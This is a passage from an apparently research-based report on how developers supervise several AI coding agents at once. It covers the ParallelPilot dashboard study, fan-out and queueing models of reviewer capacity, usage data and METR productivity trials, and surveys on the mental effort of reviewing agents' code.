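Long and colleagues found that people also respond to waiting by starting a second agent. In June 2026 they interviewed 14 people from their own research organization at Microsoft, half of them research interns, and asked them to walk through a real project on screen. They had looked for people with extensive experience of parallel sessions, so the answers can't show how common the habit is. On average, participants estimated that 45% of their coding involved several sessions at once, 49% a single session and 6% no AI. Eight usually ran three sessions, and one had handed small, isolated issues to 20 agents in the cloud.

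Developers usually started another session because the first had left them with nothing to do, but running sessions in parallel replaced that idle time with more supervision. One developer recalled the old joke in which programmers excuse their idleness by saying that their code is compiling. The excuse no longer worked, because with five or six agents running they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

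All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One participant would concentrate on the details in one window, then return to another and be unable to remember or even find what they had told the agent there. Others came across a session that had stopped some time ago with an unanswered question, which one of them called "wasting my agent's time". A developer who compared the work to playing quarterback across three sessions sometimes missed alerts from two of them while absorbed in the third.

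Those users were experienced, but less practiced people reported much the same. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel sessions, later took part in Long's experiment. Eleven said they missed changes in an agent's status, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

### How experienced users keep track

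Long and colleagues sorted what their interviewees did about these problems into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

The developers planned before starting any agent. They broke a large goal into smaller jobs and often picked one to follow closely while the others could wait. They wrote down which files mattered, what approach they preferred and how they would recognize success. Nine of the 14 had turned their usual instructions into reusable files or other materials.

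Isolating means dividing the work so that no two agents change the same things. Eleven developers did this, and many gave each agent its own branch or copy of the code. Two kept to one agent per project. One let the agents' work overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards. Another had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after the other would have. Ruth's jobs A and B both concern payments, so her two agents may well have been editing the same files.

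Logging protects against forgetting. Seven developers kept text files that recorded each session's decisions, attempts and remaining work. They used the files to remind themselves where things stood and to brief the next agent. But developers can also read these files instead of looking at the work. One developer reported reading them "quite a bit" and added, "I'm not looking at code."

Observing means arranging the screens so that every agent's state is easy to see. Ten developers kept all their sessions visible at once, for example by splitting a monitor into two to four windows, though these windows were too small to show much detail. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups often missed updates when they turned to something else, even briefly.

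Triaging is deciding which session needs attention first. The developers looked for signs that an agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error or was taking much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but developers missed them most often. Many discovered them only by clicking through their windows or noticing that a small animated icon had stopped moving.

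### A dashboard for parallel sessions

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes several existing interfaces for supervising agents. Magentic-UI lets a person and an agent plan a task together and share the work. AGDebugger lets a person edit the messages that pass among a team of agents and reset the run. ResearStudio shows a research agent's plan and actions live, so the person can step in. Zhao and colleagues point out that tools for inspecting an agent's work often provide no way to steer it, and that tools for steering often work with only one agent system.

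Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to run alongside the coding tools people already use. Its planner analyzes the jobs and the code, warns when two jobs would change the same file or one depends on the result of another, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger saves each conversation and produces short summaries. A dashboard shows a card for every job, with one line on its progress. The card blinks when the agent has asked a question, hit an error or gone quiet for too long. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the job doesn't move to the "done" column until the developer confirms the result.

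The 16 developers in the experiment worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app. Each project had six tickets, which are written requests for a feature or a fix, and a 20-minute time limit. The developers used ParallelPilot on one project and GitHub Copilot in the ordinary way on the other, again in varied order. With Copilot, they could open several sessions, ask for a plan or keep notes. The figures below are averages, except in the third row, and the ratings run from 1 to 7.

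| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most sessions running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Rating: tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Rating: switching sessions disrupted focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Rating: noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
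| Rating: felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Rating: interventions successfully redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. Trust in the output and confidence about delegating without watching also showed no significant change.

The gain in speed is large for a tool that didn't change the coding agents. It may come more from the planner than from the dashboard. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination rose most also tended to gain most in tickets completed. Those whose ratings of monitoring rose most felt more efficient but showed no clear gain in output. With only 16 people and no correction for the number of comparisons, this is weak evidence at best. The explanation is plausible, though, because two agents that overwrite each other's work cause rework even if someone notices quickly.

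The increase in sessions is less meaningful than it looks because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three agents. The measured difference in output, however, may be too small, for two reasons. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned to the second project, especially by asking about shared files and the order of jobs. Also, anyone who finished all six tickets had no more work to do.

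The test's conditions limit how far its results apply to ordinary work. Twenty minutes is short enough for people to remember roughly what each agent is doing, so the results provide little evidence about picking up a session after lunch or the next morning. The participants worked at the company that built the tool and knew which of the two setups was new.

Above all, nobody had to review the code or merge it into a larger program. The researchers compared the screen recordings with the resulting code to confirm that the developers had implemented the tickets they reported as complete, but they call this check lightweight. Ruth, by contrast, spent 16 minutes of her hour reviewing. A similar check would have counted C's job as complete at 9:33, when the forty tests arrived and she started working on them.

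### Seeing that an agent needs help, and knowing what to do about it

These results suggest that a good dashboard can greatly reduce the need to watch for finished, stalled and waiting agents. ParallelPilot did far less to help people judge an agent's work. When Long and colleagues asked which setup had made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

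Their interviews suggest why. Developers can see from a blinking card that a session needs checking, but they still need to understand the code to judge whether the agent's approach is sensible, and a one-line summary shows very little of that code. An agent that is doing the wrong thing also doesn't trigger an alert while it works. One developer noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" with ParallelPilot, and asked fewer follow-up questions.

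Some developers thought that checking on the agents had been useful. Two said that in their normal work, each switch between sessions made them reconstruct what the agent was doing, which helped them remember it. They did this less with the dashboard. One developer described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another reported "not thinking as hard". If they are right, some of the effort that ParallelPilot removed had kept developers ready to intervene. However, these are remarks from a few people after 20 minutes with a new tool, and the experiment didn't test how well anyone understood the code.

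Showing the work itself more clearly may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps. People found errors faster with the new record and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. Confidence was also a poor guide in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The 36 participants readily spotted an agent's faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they were often highly confident when they missed defects that set off no warning.

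Sidecar comes closer to supporting judgment than a status card, because it shows people particular decisions while they can still change them. Its users still had to be able to assess what it showed them. One participant, a designer with no coding background, received suggestions about real gaps in an algorithm her web tool used. She considered them irrelevant because she had deliberately left that layer of the work to the agent. She would have preferred to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font.

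## How many agents can one person supervise?

In the experiment by Long and colleagues, developers with a dashboard ran more agents at once and finished more tickets. Adding agents can't raise output indefinitely, because every agent eventually needs the same person's attention. Robotics researchers studied this limit two decades ago, when they wanted one operator to run several machines, and developed a formula for it with two inputs.

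### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed in 2003 to judge robots by how much human attention they use up. Neglect time is how long a robot can usefully run before it needs a person. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it going again. For a background agent, that means reviewing what it has produced and writing the next instruction. Fan-out is the number of robots or agents one person can keep usefully busy:

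fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each of Ruth's agents runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of her attention. While one agent runs, she can visit three others, so she can supervise four in all (12/4 + 1 = 4). Four agents take all of her attention, since each needs 4 minutes out of every 16.

Those 4 minutes don't include the time she needs to remember what the agent was doing. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) that a robot's performance may keep falling while its operator gets back up to speed. If Ruth needs 2 more minutes to catch up, each visit takes 6 minutes and the fan-out drops to 12/6 + 1 = 3. Two minutes is a modest allowance, since Parnin estimated that programmers typically take 10 to 15 minutes to make their first edit.

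When the robots differ, Crandall and colleagues check whether each one's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose Ruth has one agent that needs 4 minutes of her time after every 12-minute run, and another that runs for an hour and then takes 20 minutes to review. Together they need only half her time, but if the first agent finishes while she is reviewing the second agent's work, the first may have to wait 8 minutes or more.

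Neglect time is also hard to measure. An agent that misunderstands its task after 3 minutes and carries on for another 9 has a neglect time of 3 minutes, even though its log shows a 12-minute run. Olsen and Wood described a related problem with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004). They timed how long a robot could keep going alone and found that this overestimated how long people left it alone. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle.

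*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage. If Ruth's agents can run alone for 12 minutes but she trusts them for only 4, and each check takes her 4 minutes, her fan-out is 2.

### The queue for one reviewer

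The formula assumes that each agent finishes just as Ruth becomes free. In practice, two agents sometimes finish together and one has to wait, while at other times all of them are running and she has nothing to review. She can't use that idle time to review work that isn't finished yet, so the formula gives an upper bound.

Queueing theory has a standard model for this, originally for a few machines that break down at random and one person who repairs them. Suppose run times and review times vary randomly around averages of 12 and 4 minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones. With two agents, there are three possible situations:

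- Both agents are running and Ruth is free.
- One is running and Ruth is reviewing the other's work.
- Ruth is reviewing one agent's work and the other is waiting.

When both are running, one of them finishes every 6 minutes on average. Ruth takes 4 minutes to clear a result, so over a long day she spends 4/6 as much time in the second situation as in the first. By the same reasoning, she spends 4/12 as much time in the third as in the second. The three are therefore in the ratio 1 : 0.67 : 0.22, and she is free for 1/1.89, or 53%, of the time. She reviews for the other 47%. At 15 reviews per hour of solid reviewing, that comes to about 7.1 results an hour. The same calculation for one to five agents gives these figures:

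| Agents | Results per hour | Added by the last agent | Share of time Ruth is reviewing | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 25% | none |
| 2 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 47% | 1.0 min |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 65% | 2.4 min |
| 4 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 79% | 4.2 min |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 89% | 6.5 min |

Four agents would deliver 15 results an hour with perfect timing, but only 11.9 with random timing. Adding a fifth agent still leaves the rate below 15.

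The table also depends on Ruth reviewing as quickly with five agents as with one. If keeping track of five jobs stretches each visit to 6 minutes, five agents yield 9.6 results an hour, slightly fewer than three agents did with 4-minute visits. She would also spend 96% of her time reviewing.

People may get worse at the work well before that point. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Ruth would stay below that level with three agents and exceed it with four. The threshold comes from research on operators of automated systems, so it may not hold for people reading code. Ruth also has a proposal to write, and the only time for it in the table is the gaps between reviews.

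### Experiments with drones and robots

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions to destroy targets. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one easier and one harder.

Drones sometimes waited because the operator was busy with another one, as in the queueing model, but more often because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell added the waits to interaction time in the fan-out formula, which lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. If each of Ruth's agents waits 4 minutes before she gets to it, the corrected formula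 gives her a fan-out of 12/(4 + 4) + 1 = 2.5.

More automation helped but didn't solve the problem. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, but waiting still cut predicted capacity by 36%. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and they couldn't control even four effectively. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak. For agent users, the most useful finding is still that operators didn't notice some of the waits, because a clear alert can shorten those waits without making anyone review faster.

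In other simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft. Olsen and Wood's experiments suggest why the range is so wide. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, with 18 simulated robots each and cash prizes for the fastest. Olsen and Wood measured the average number of robots moving at any one time.

| Type of robot | Maze with more obstacles | Maze with fewer obstacles |
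|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The controls were the same throughout, so nearly all of the sixfold difference came from the robots' abilities and the difficulty of the maze. A small screen that required scrolling cut the figure for the planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

People kept 4.4 of the slowest bouncing robots moving but only 1.6 of the fastest, because fast robots got stuck sooner. A faster coding agent should lower fan-out in the same way, even though its user gets more done. Olsen and Goodrich had already noted that designers could raise neglect time by slowing a robot down. Fan-out is therefore useful for spotting overload but is a poor measure to maximize.

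Some tasks also limit how many robots can work at once. When Olsen and Wood started all the robots in one corner of the maze, the robots were too crowded for many of them to get moving. Six coding jobs that all change the same file are likely to have a similar problem, however attentive the developer is.

### How many agents people actually run

Most people run fewer agents than even the cautious estimates allow. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a week of Codex use in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 11% never ran two at once, and 29% reached five or more. OpenAI's staff know the tools well and have no usage limits. The figures are also peaks for the week, and any overlap of more than 30 seconds counted.

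Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports a similar pattern in a month of Claude Code records. 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, and users ran more than one agent in only 6.1% of active time. Jellyfish suggests that people run so few because their attention is limited.

A simpler explanation is that most runs are too short for the user to check on other agents in the meantime. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, covers 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The agent finished responding to half of the prompts within 63 seconds. If its user needs 2 minutes to read the result and reply, the fan-out is about 1.5, and a second agent will often be waiting. In sessions with more than one prompt, the agent typically spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for its user. That time includes lunch breaks and overnight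 gaps, so it is a poor measure of how long reviews take.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject: OpenAI sells Codex, Microsoft owns GitHub, and Jellyfish sells software for tracking how engineering teams work. None of them obviously gains from reporting that most customers run one or two agents, so that finding is fairly believable. Jellyfish's claim that people who run more agents are more productive deserves less trust. Jellyfish reports a median of 2.3 code commits an hour for people who reached four or more agents, and a median of zero for people who only ever ran one. But the one-agent group had typically used Claude Code for only 0.7 hours in the month, compared with 32.5 hours for the group that reached four or more.

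In February 2026, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published an analysis of time saved in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR divided this by the time the staff member spent. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. That person often had more than ten terminal windows open, so counting open sessions would greatly overstate how many agents were working.

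METR doesn't claim that running more agents caused the savings, and there are other explanations. The same person used Claude Code for about 11 hours a day, compared with one to four hours for the others. The method also favors people with parallel sessions. It counts only ten-minute periods in which someone typed a message, so half an hour spent reading an agent's work without typing counts as no time. METR treats its factors as soft upper limits on real gains, partly because people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI.

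### Longer runs and bigger results

People are giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

Larger jobs increase neglect time, but they usually leave more to review. If Ruth's runs double to 24 minutes and her visits still take 4 minutes, her fan-out rises from 4 to 7. If her visits also double, to 8 minutes, her fan-out stays at 4. If her visits triple to 12 minutes, perhaps because the parts of a big change affect one another, it falls to 3. The usage records from OpenAI, Jellyfish and GitHub don't measure review time, so we can't tell from them which of these is happening.

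Longer runs would help Ruth supervise more agents even if reviews grew in proportion. If both doubled in length, she would have to recover context half as often. With 2 minutes of recovery per visit, 12-minute runs and 4-minute reviews give a fan-out of 3, while 24-minute runs and 8-minute reviews give 3.4.

Long runs also tend to need better instructions. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but its operator could spend so long writing the orders that using the robot saved no attention. METR's heaviest user wrote detailed plans and told the agents how to verify their own work. The agents then sometimes ran for one to three hours or more. That planning counts as interaction time, even though it comes before the run.

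### Letting machines check first

At 9:45 Ruth opened B's work, saw that two checks had failed and sent it back. A script could have done that. Park and colleagues found developers setting up loops in which one agent reviews another's work and sends it back until the reviewer finds no more problems. One developer had other agents watch for any that got stuck. Another said that work had "already been checked for obvious mistakes" by the time they looked at it.

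In the queueing model, taking a minute off each visit helps Ruth more than adding a fifth agent. If automated checks cut her average visit from 4 minutes to 3 and runs still average 12 minutes, four agents deliver 13.8 results an hour and she is busy 69% of the time. Five agents with 4-minute visits deliver fewer results and keep her busy 89% of the time.

The saving could be smaller in practice. Automated checks remove the easy visits, so the remaining ones are harder and may take longer on average. Mistakes that get past both the checks and the reviewer also create more work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this for a team whose tasks arrive at random. In the model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if enough tasks go through it and if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the job by hand. AI can also reduce the human time each task needs and still make tasks wait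 longer. The model also implies that checking more carefully isn't always the rational response when reviewers are short of time.

### Limiting agents or limiting unread work

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the number of agents. US drone rules set such a limit. ASSURE (2021), a drone research alliance, reported that they then prohibited one person from operating several aircraft at once. For coding agents, Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends running only as many as one can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. He argues that running twenty agents feels productive even when they finish little work. If he is right, people would do better to choose a limit in advance than to wait until they feel overloaded. His advice is based on experience, not an experiment, but it fits the model, in which three agents already take up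 two-thirds of Ruth's time.

No fixed number suits every job, however. Olsen and Wood's participants kept between 1.5 and 9 robots moving, depending on the robot and the maze, and coding tasks probably vary at least as much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting the review load instead. An organization would limit each reviewer to the workload they can sustain at each level of risk, and track how long requests wait and how often reviewers catch errors planted as a test. When the load exceeded the limit, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A person working alone could use a simpler rule, such as starting no new tasks while two results are unread. That would allow five agents on simple jobs and perhaps only two on difficult ones.

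Osmani also recommends reviewing in batches. Suppose Ruth alternates between reviewing all four agents' work for about 16 minutes and writing her proposal for 16. Each agent has 28 minutes between reviews, long enough for about nine in ten runs to finish. She gets roughly seven results an hour and has about half the hour for her proposal. Two agents would give her about the same results and writing time if she answered them as soon as they finished, but the seven interruptions an hour would split her writing into short stretches instead of 16-minute blocks.

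The drawback is that her agents sit idle more than half the time, and one that stops early with a question may wait almost half an hour for an answer. Idle software costs little, so this seems acceptable for routine jobs that aren't urgent. Osmani gives such jobs to background agents if the jobs are also self-contained, and advises against running several agents at once when the work is mostly judgment, such as a strange bug or a design decision.

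## Do agents make work less mentally demanding?

The queueing model accounts for how long a review takes, but not how hard it is. Most developers say AI has made their work easier, but when researchers ask about particular activities or tasks, many of the same people describe demanding work.

### Less work, but hard work

The most direct evidence on agents comes from the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, which ran in August and September 2026. 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. The survey also listed ten activities involved in supervising agents and asked how mentally demanding each one was. 63% rated at least five of the ten as very or extremely demanding. These three got that rating most often:

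- making sense of code that they hadn't written themselves, and reviewing it (59%)
- keeping up with changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%)
- not knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%)

Half of all respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of the activities were very or extremely demanding. The published figures imply that about 60% of those who reported a lighter workload found supervision this demanding, compared with about three-quarters of the 35 or so who didn't.

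To say whether agents reduce their workload, people also have to compare working with agents to working without them, which the ten ratings don't require. A developer can find reviewing unfamiliar code extremely demanding but still easier than writing it. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird reported in 2013, long before coding agents, that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. The 63% figure therefore shows that supervision is hard, but not that work has become harder overall. Some people may also keep their workload down by checking less, since half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand.

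Wu and colleagues discarded most of the 583 survey responses they received. They offered each participant six dollars and recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They first removed 122 responses that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had similar problems. Completion times for the remaining social media responses fell into two distinct groups, so they dropped the 251 that took under 13 minutes. They then examined 38 suspicious cases by hand and excluded seven. This screening may have removed some honest people who answer quickly, but the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment channels, which makes it less likely that the screening produced them. A bigger limitation is that the survey reached only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up on agents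 because supervising them was too much trouble.

Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more strongly that agents had reduced their satisfaction with their work (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to agree more strongly that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). These correlations are moderate and don't show which came first. Demanding supervision could make people dissatisfied, or dissatisfied people may find every part of the job more draining.

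The demands of supervision were much less closely related to whether people enjoyed coding with agents. About a quarter of respondents said both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Both can be true, since someone can enjoy watching an agent build a feature in ten minutes and still miss the satisfaction of having built it themselves.

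### Rating one task at a time

*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-day study of developers at two California offices of the software company SAP, conducted in the second quarter of 2025. The developers kept a paper diary, noting when each task started and ended, whether they had used generative AI, and their cognitive load on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis covers 21 developers and nearly 400 tasks.

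The developers rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after adjusting for task length, differences between people, and whether the task was mainly development, collaboration or something else.

Adjusting for job length could hide some of AI's benefit. If AI turns a two-hour job into a one-hour job, the analysis compares it with other one-hour jobs, when the fair comparison is with the two-hour job. This probably doesn't matter much, because each extra minute was associated with only 0.007 points more load. Saving a whole hour would therefore lower the expected rating by about 0.4 points, less than half of the difference.

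A more serious problem is that the "other" category included lunch and other breaks. An administrative task done with AI will seem demanding compared with a break. A companion paper by Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, covered only development tasks. The average rating was 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without, a difference of 0.58. This is probably the better estimate for programming, although it isn't adjusted for length.

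The developers also wore a wristband that recorded their pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. The researchers tested whether any of eleven measures derived from these signals helped explain the ratings after accounting for the type of task, its length and whether it involved AI. Only variation in skin temperature did. Temperature varied less during tasks that people rated as more demanding, but this explained under 2% of the variation in ratings and may only reflect people sitting still when they concentrate. The wristband data therefore neither confirm nor refute the extra load that people reported.

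### Do people save AI for the hard tasks?

The diary can't show that AI caused the higher ratings, because the developers chose when to use it. Ruth might change the label on a button by hand but turn to AI to find out why the system counts some refunds twice. She would then rate her AI tasks higher than her other tasks, even if AI made each AI task easier.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues consider this explanation less likely, because the developers said they used AI mainly for monotonous and routine work. They suspect the extra load came from writing prompts, switching between tools, and checking and correcting the output. But the diary didn't record how difficult each task was, and "development" covers everything from fixing a typo to a redesign, so the developers' general remarks about routine work don't rule this explanation out.

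Other results from the same study give it some support. On the first and last days, the developers did short tasks chosen by the researchers, such as debugging, writing tests and summarizing, and rated the workload of each on the NASA Task Load Index. Half of them had GitHub Copilot in the first session, and all had it in the second. Developers rated the workload lower when they used only Copilot's suggestions as they typed, or only its chat, than when they used no AI. When they used both on one task, they rated the workload about the same as without AI.

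The researchers set these tasks, so the developers couldn't save Copilot for the hardest ones, and the extra load disappeared. But they could still choose how to use Copilot, and those who turned to the chat after trying suggestions may have done so because they were stuck. Short exercises are also much easier to check than a change to a large company's software. Harder tasks probably account for some of the difference in the diaries, and checking for some of the rest, but the study can't show how much.

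Earlier research doesn't settle the question either. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, found that studies of AI assistants disagreed about cognitive load. One study found no significant difference on any part of the NASA index between coding with and without an early version of ChatGPT. The review attributes the disagreement to differences in the measures of load, the participants' experience, their tasks and the tools' capabilities.

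The diary study and most of this earlier research also concern assistants that answer one request at a time. The SAP developers mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT, and the diary recorded whether they had used AI but not how. They probably did little of the waiting and switching between sessions that background agents involve.

### How the same people can give both answers

Before the diary study began, the SAP developers tended to agree that AI reduced their mental effort, averaging 3.59 on a scale where 3 was neutral and 5 was strong agreement. During the study, however, they rated their AI tasks as more demanding than their other tasks.

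Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, also found that engineers thought, on average, that AI helped slightly with the mental effort their work required. They surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. The engineers rated AI's effect on mental effort from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average was 3.74 in the first survey and 3.60 in the second, a decline small enough to be chance.

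Other answers suggest that working with AI was becoming less pleasant for some people. The share who said AI worsened at least one of three things (mental effort, the speed of feedback or the ability to concentrate) rose from 14% to 27%, with concentration the most common complaint. Yet 84% of respondents reported higher productivity in both surveys, and changes in people's experience did not correlate with changes in how productive they felt. Like the survey by Wu and colleagues, these surveys did not include people who had stopped using AI.

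Overall impressions can differ from task-by-task ratings because of memory. People summing up six months of work rely on the episodes that come to mind, and a day when AI saved hours of tedious work is easier to remember than fifty slightly tiring reviews. Ratings made the same day depend much less on memory.

Both kinds of answer can also be accurate at once. Suppose Ruth would need two hours to fix the refund problem by hand and would rate the work 4 out of 7. With an agent, she spends half an hour on the brief and the review and rates that work 5. If total effort is roughly the rating multiplied by the hours, hers falls from 8 to 2.5. She can truthfully say both that the agent saved her effort and that the work was more demanding while it lasted.

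Her total effort depends on how she uses the 90 minutes she has saved. If she spends them on three more jobs of the same kind, her total for the two hours is 10, compared with 8 by hand. She has finished four jobs, each with less than a third of the effort it would take by hand, but she is more tired. Ratings aren't exact enough to treat this arithmetic as more than an illustration, but it shows why effort per job, per hour and per day can move in different directions. Wu and colleagues asked about the mental effort required for tasks, which is closest to effort per job. The SAP ratings are probably closest to effort per hour. Neither study measured effort over a whole day.

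### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers' impressions of AI can be wrong. In METR's well-known 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. Vella and Blincoe point out that the small sample and the variety of tasks make it hard to generalize from this result.

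The trial measured time, not mental effort. The developers may have misjudged the time because the work felt easier and they took this as a sign that it was going faster. If so, they may still have been right about the effort. The trial can't confirm this explanation, but it does show that a large majority reporting a benefit isn't proof of one, which also applies to the 83% in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

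METR's newer data suggest that the earlier slowdown has ended. Its second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both estimates are compatible with no effect (METR, 2026). The true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR decided to redesign the study because these problems made the results unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of about 20% after adjustments that deliberately favored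 a high figure.

Some developers using background agents couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. They would probably also find it hard to say how much effort the task took.

More recent models have brought further gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI.

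One developer who didn't want to work without AI told METR that "my head's going to explode" from doing too much the old way, and compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This developer clearly finds working with AI easier. But people who say that AI reduces their mental effort may be comparing it with manual work that now seems harder than it did when they did it every day.

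### Where the effort goes

If agents write the code and people check it, people should spend less time writing and more time checking. The drop in writing time is well supported. In Vella and Blincoe's second survey, 82% of engineers said they spent less time writing code when they used AI.

The evidence that people spend more time checking is weaker. Vella and Blincoe combined answers about reviewing, testing and debugging into one score, where 3 meant about the same time as without AI. The average was 2.77 in the first survey and 2.92 in the second, so people reported spending slightly less time on checking. The balance still shifted toward checking over the six months, partly because time spent on writing, designing and refactoring fell further.

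These figures may miss some of the work. Vella and Blincoe think people may not count reading an AI's suggestion, or deciding whether to accept it, as "reviewing" or "testing". They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Older categories leave out directing altogether, because an engineer writing a brief for an AI isn't writing code and doesn't yet have anything to review.

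Company records show a clearer increase in checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. Much of this extra work may fall on colleagues, so the person who ran the agent could sincerely report a lighter workload. The study measured activity, so it doesn't show how tiring the reviews were.

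*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) describes another demand, choosing among several plausible solutions from the AI. The column draws on only eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, so it is more useful as a description of the problem than as evidence of how common it is.

For most people who continue to use AI, a given job probably takes less effort than before, since many of them report this and agents now do much of the work. The remaining effort seems to consist more of directing and checking, which people find demanding. A dashboard like the one Long and colleagues tested can make agents easier to track, but it helps less with judging unfamiliar code, the most demanding activity in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

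It is still unknown whether agents make the whole working day easier, and the answer probably depends on how much extra work people take on. Someone who uses an agent for one tedious job and then spends an hour on their own writing may well finish the day less tired. But if they fill every saved minute with another agent session, they lose the routine work that used to give them a rest between difficult decisions. A better test would randomly assign people to days with and without background agents, and ask them to rate their effort every hour and again in the evening.

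## Is supervising agents burning people out?

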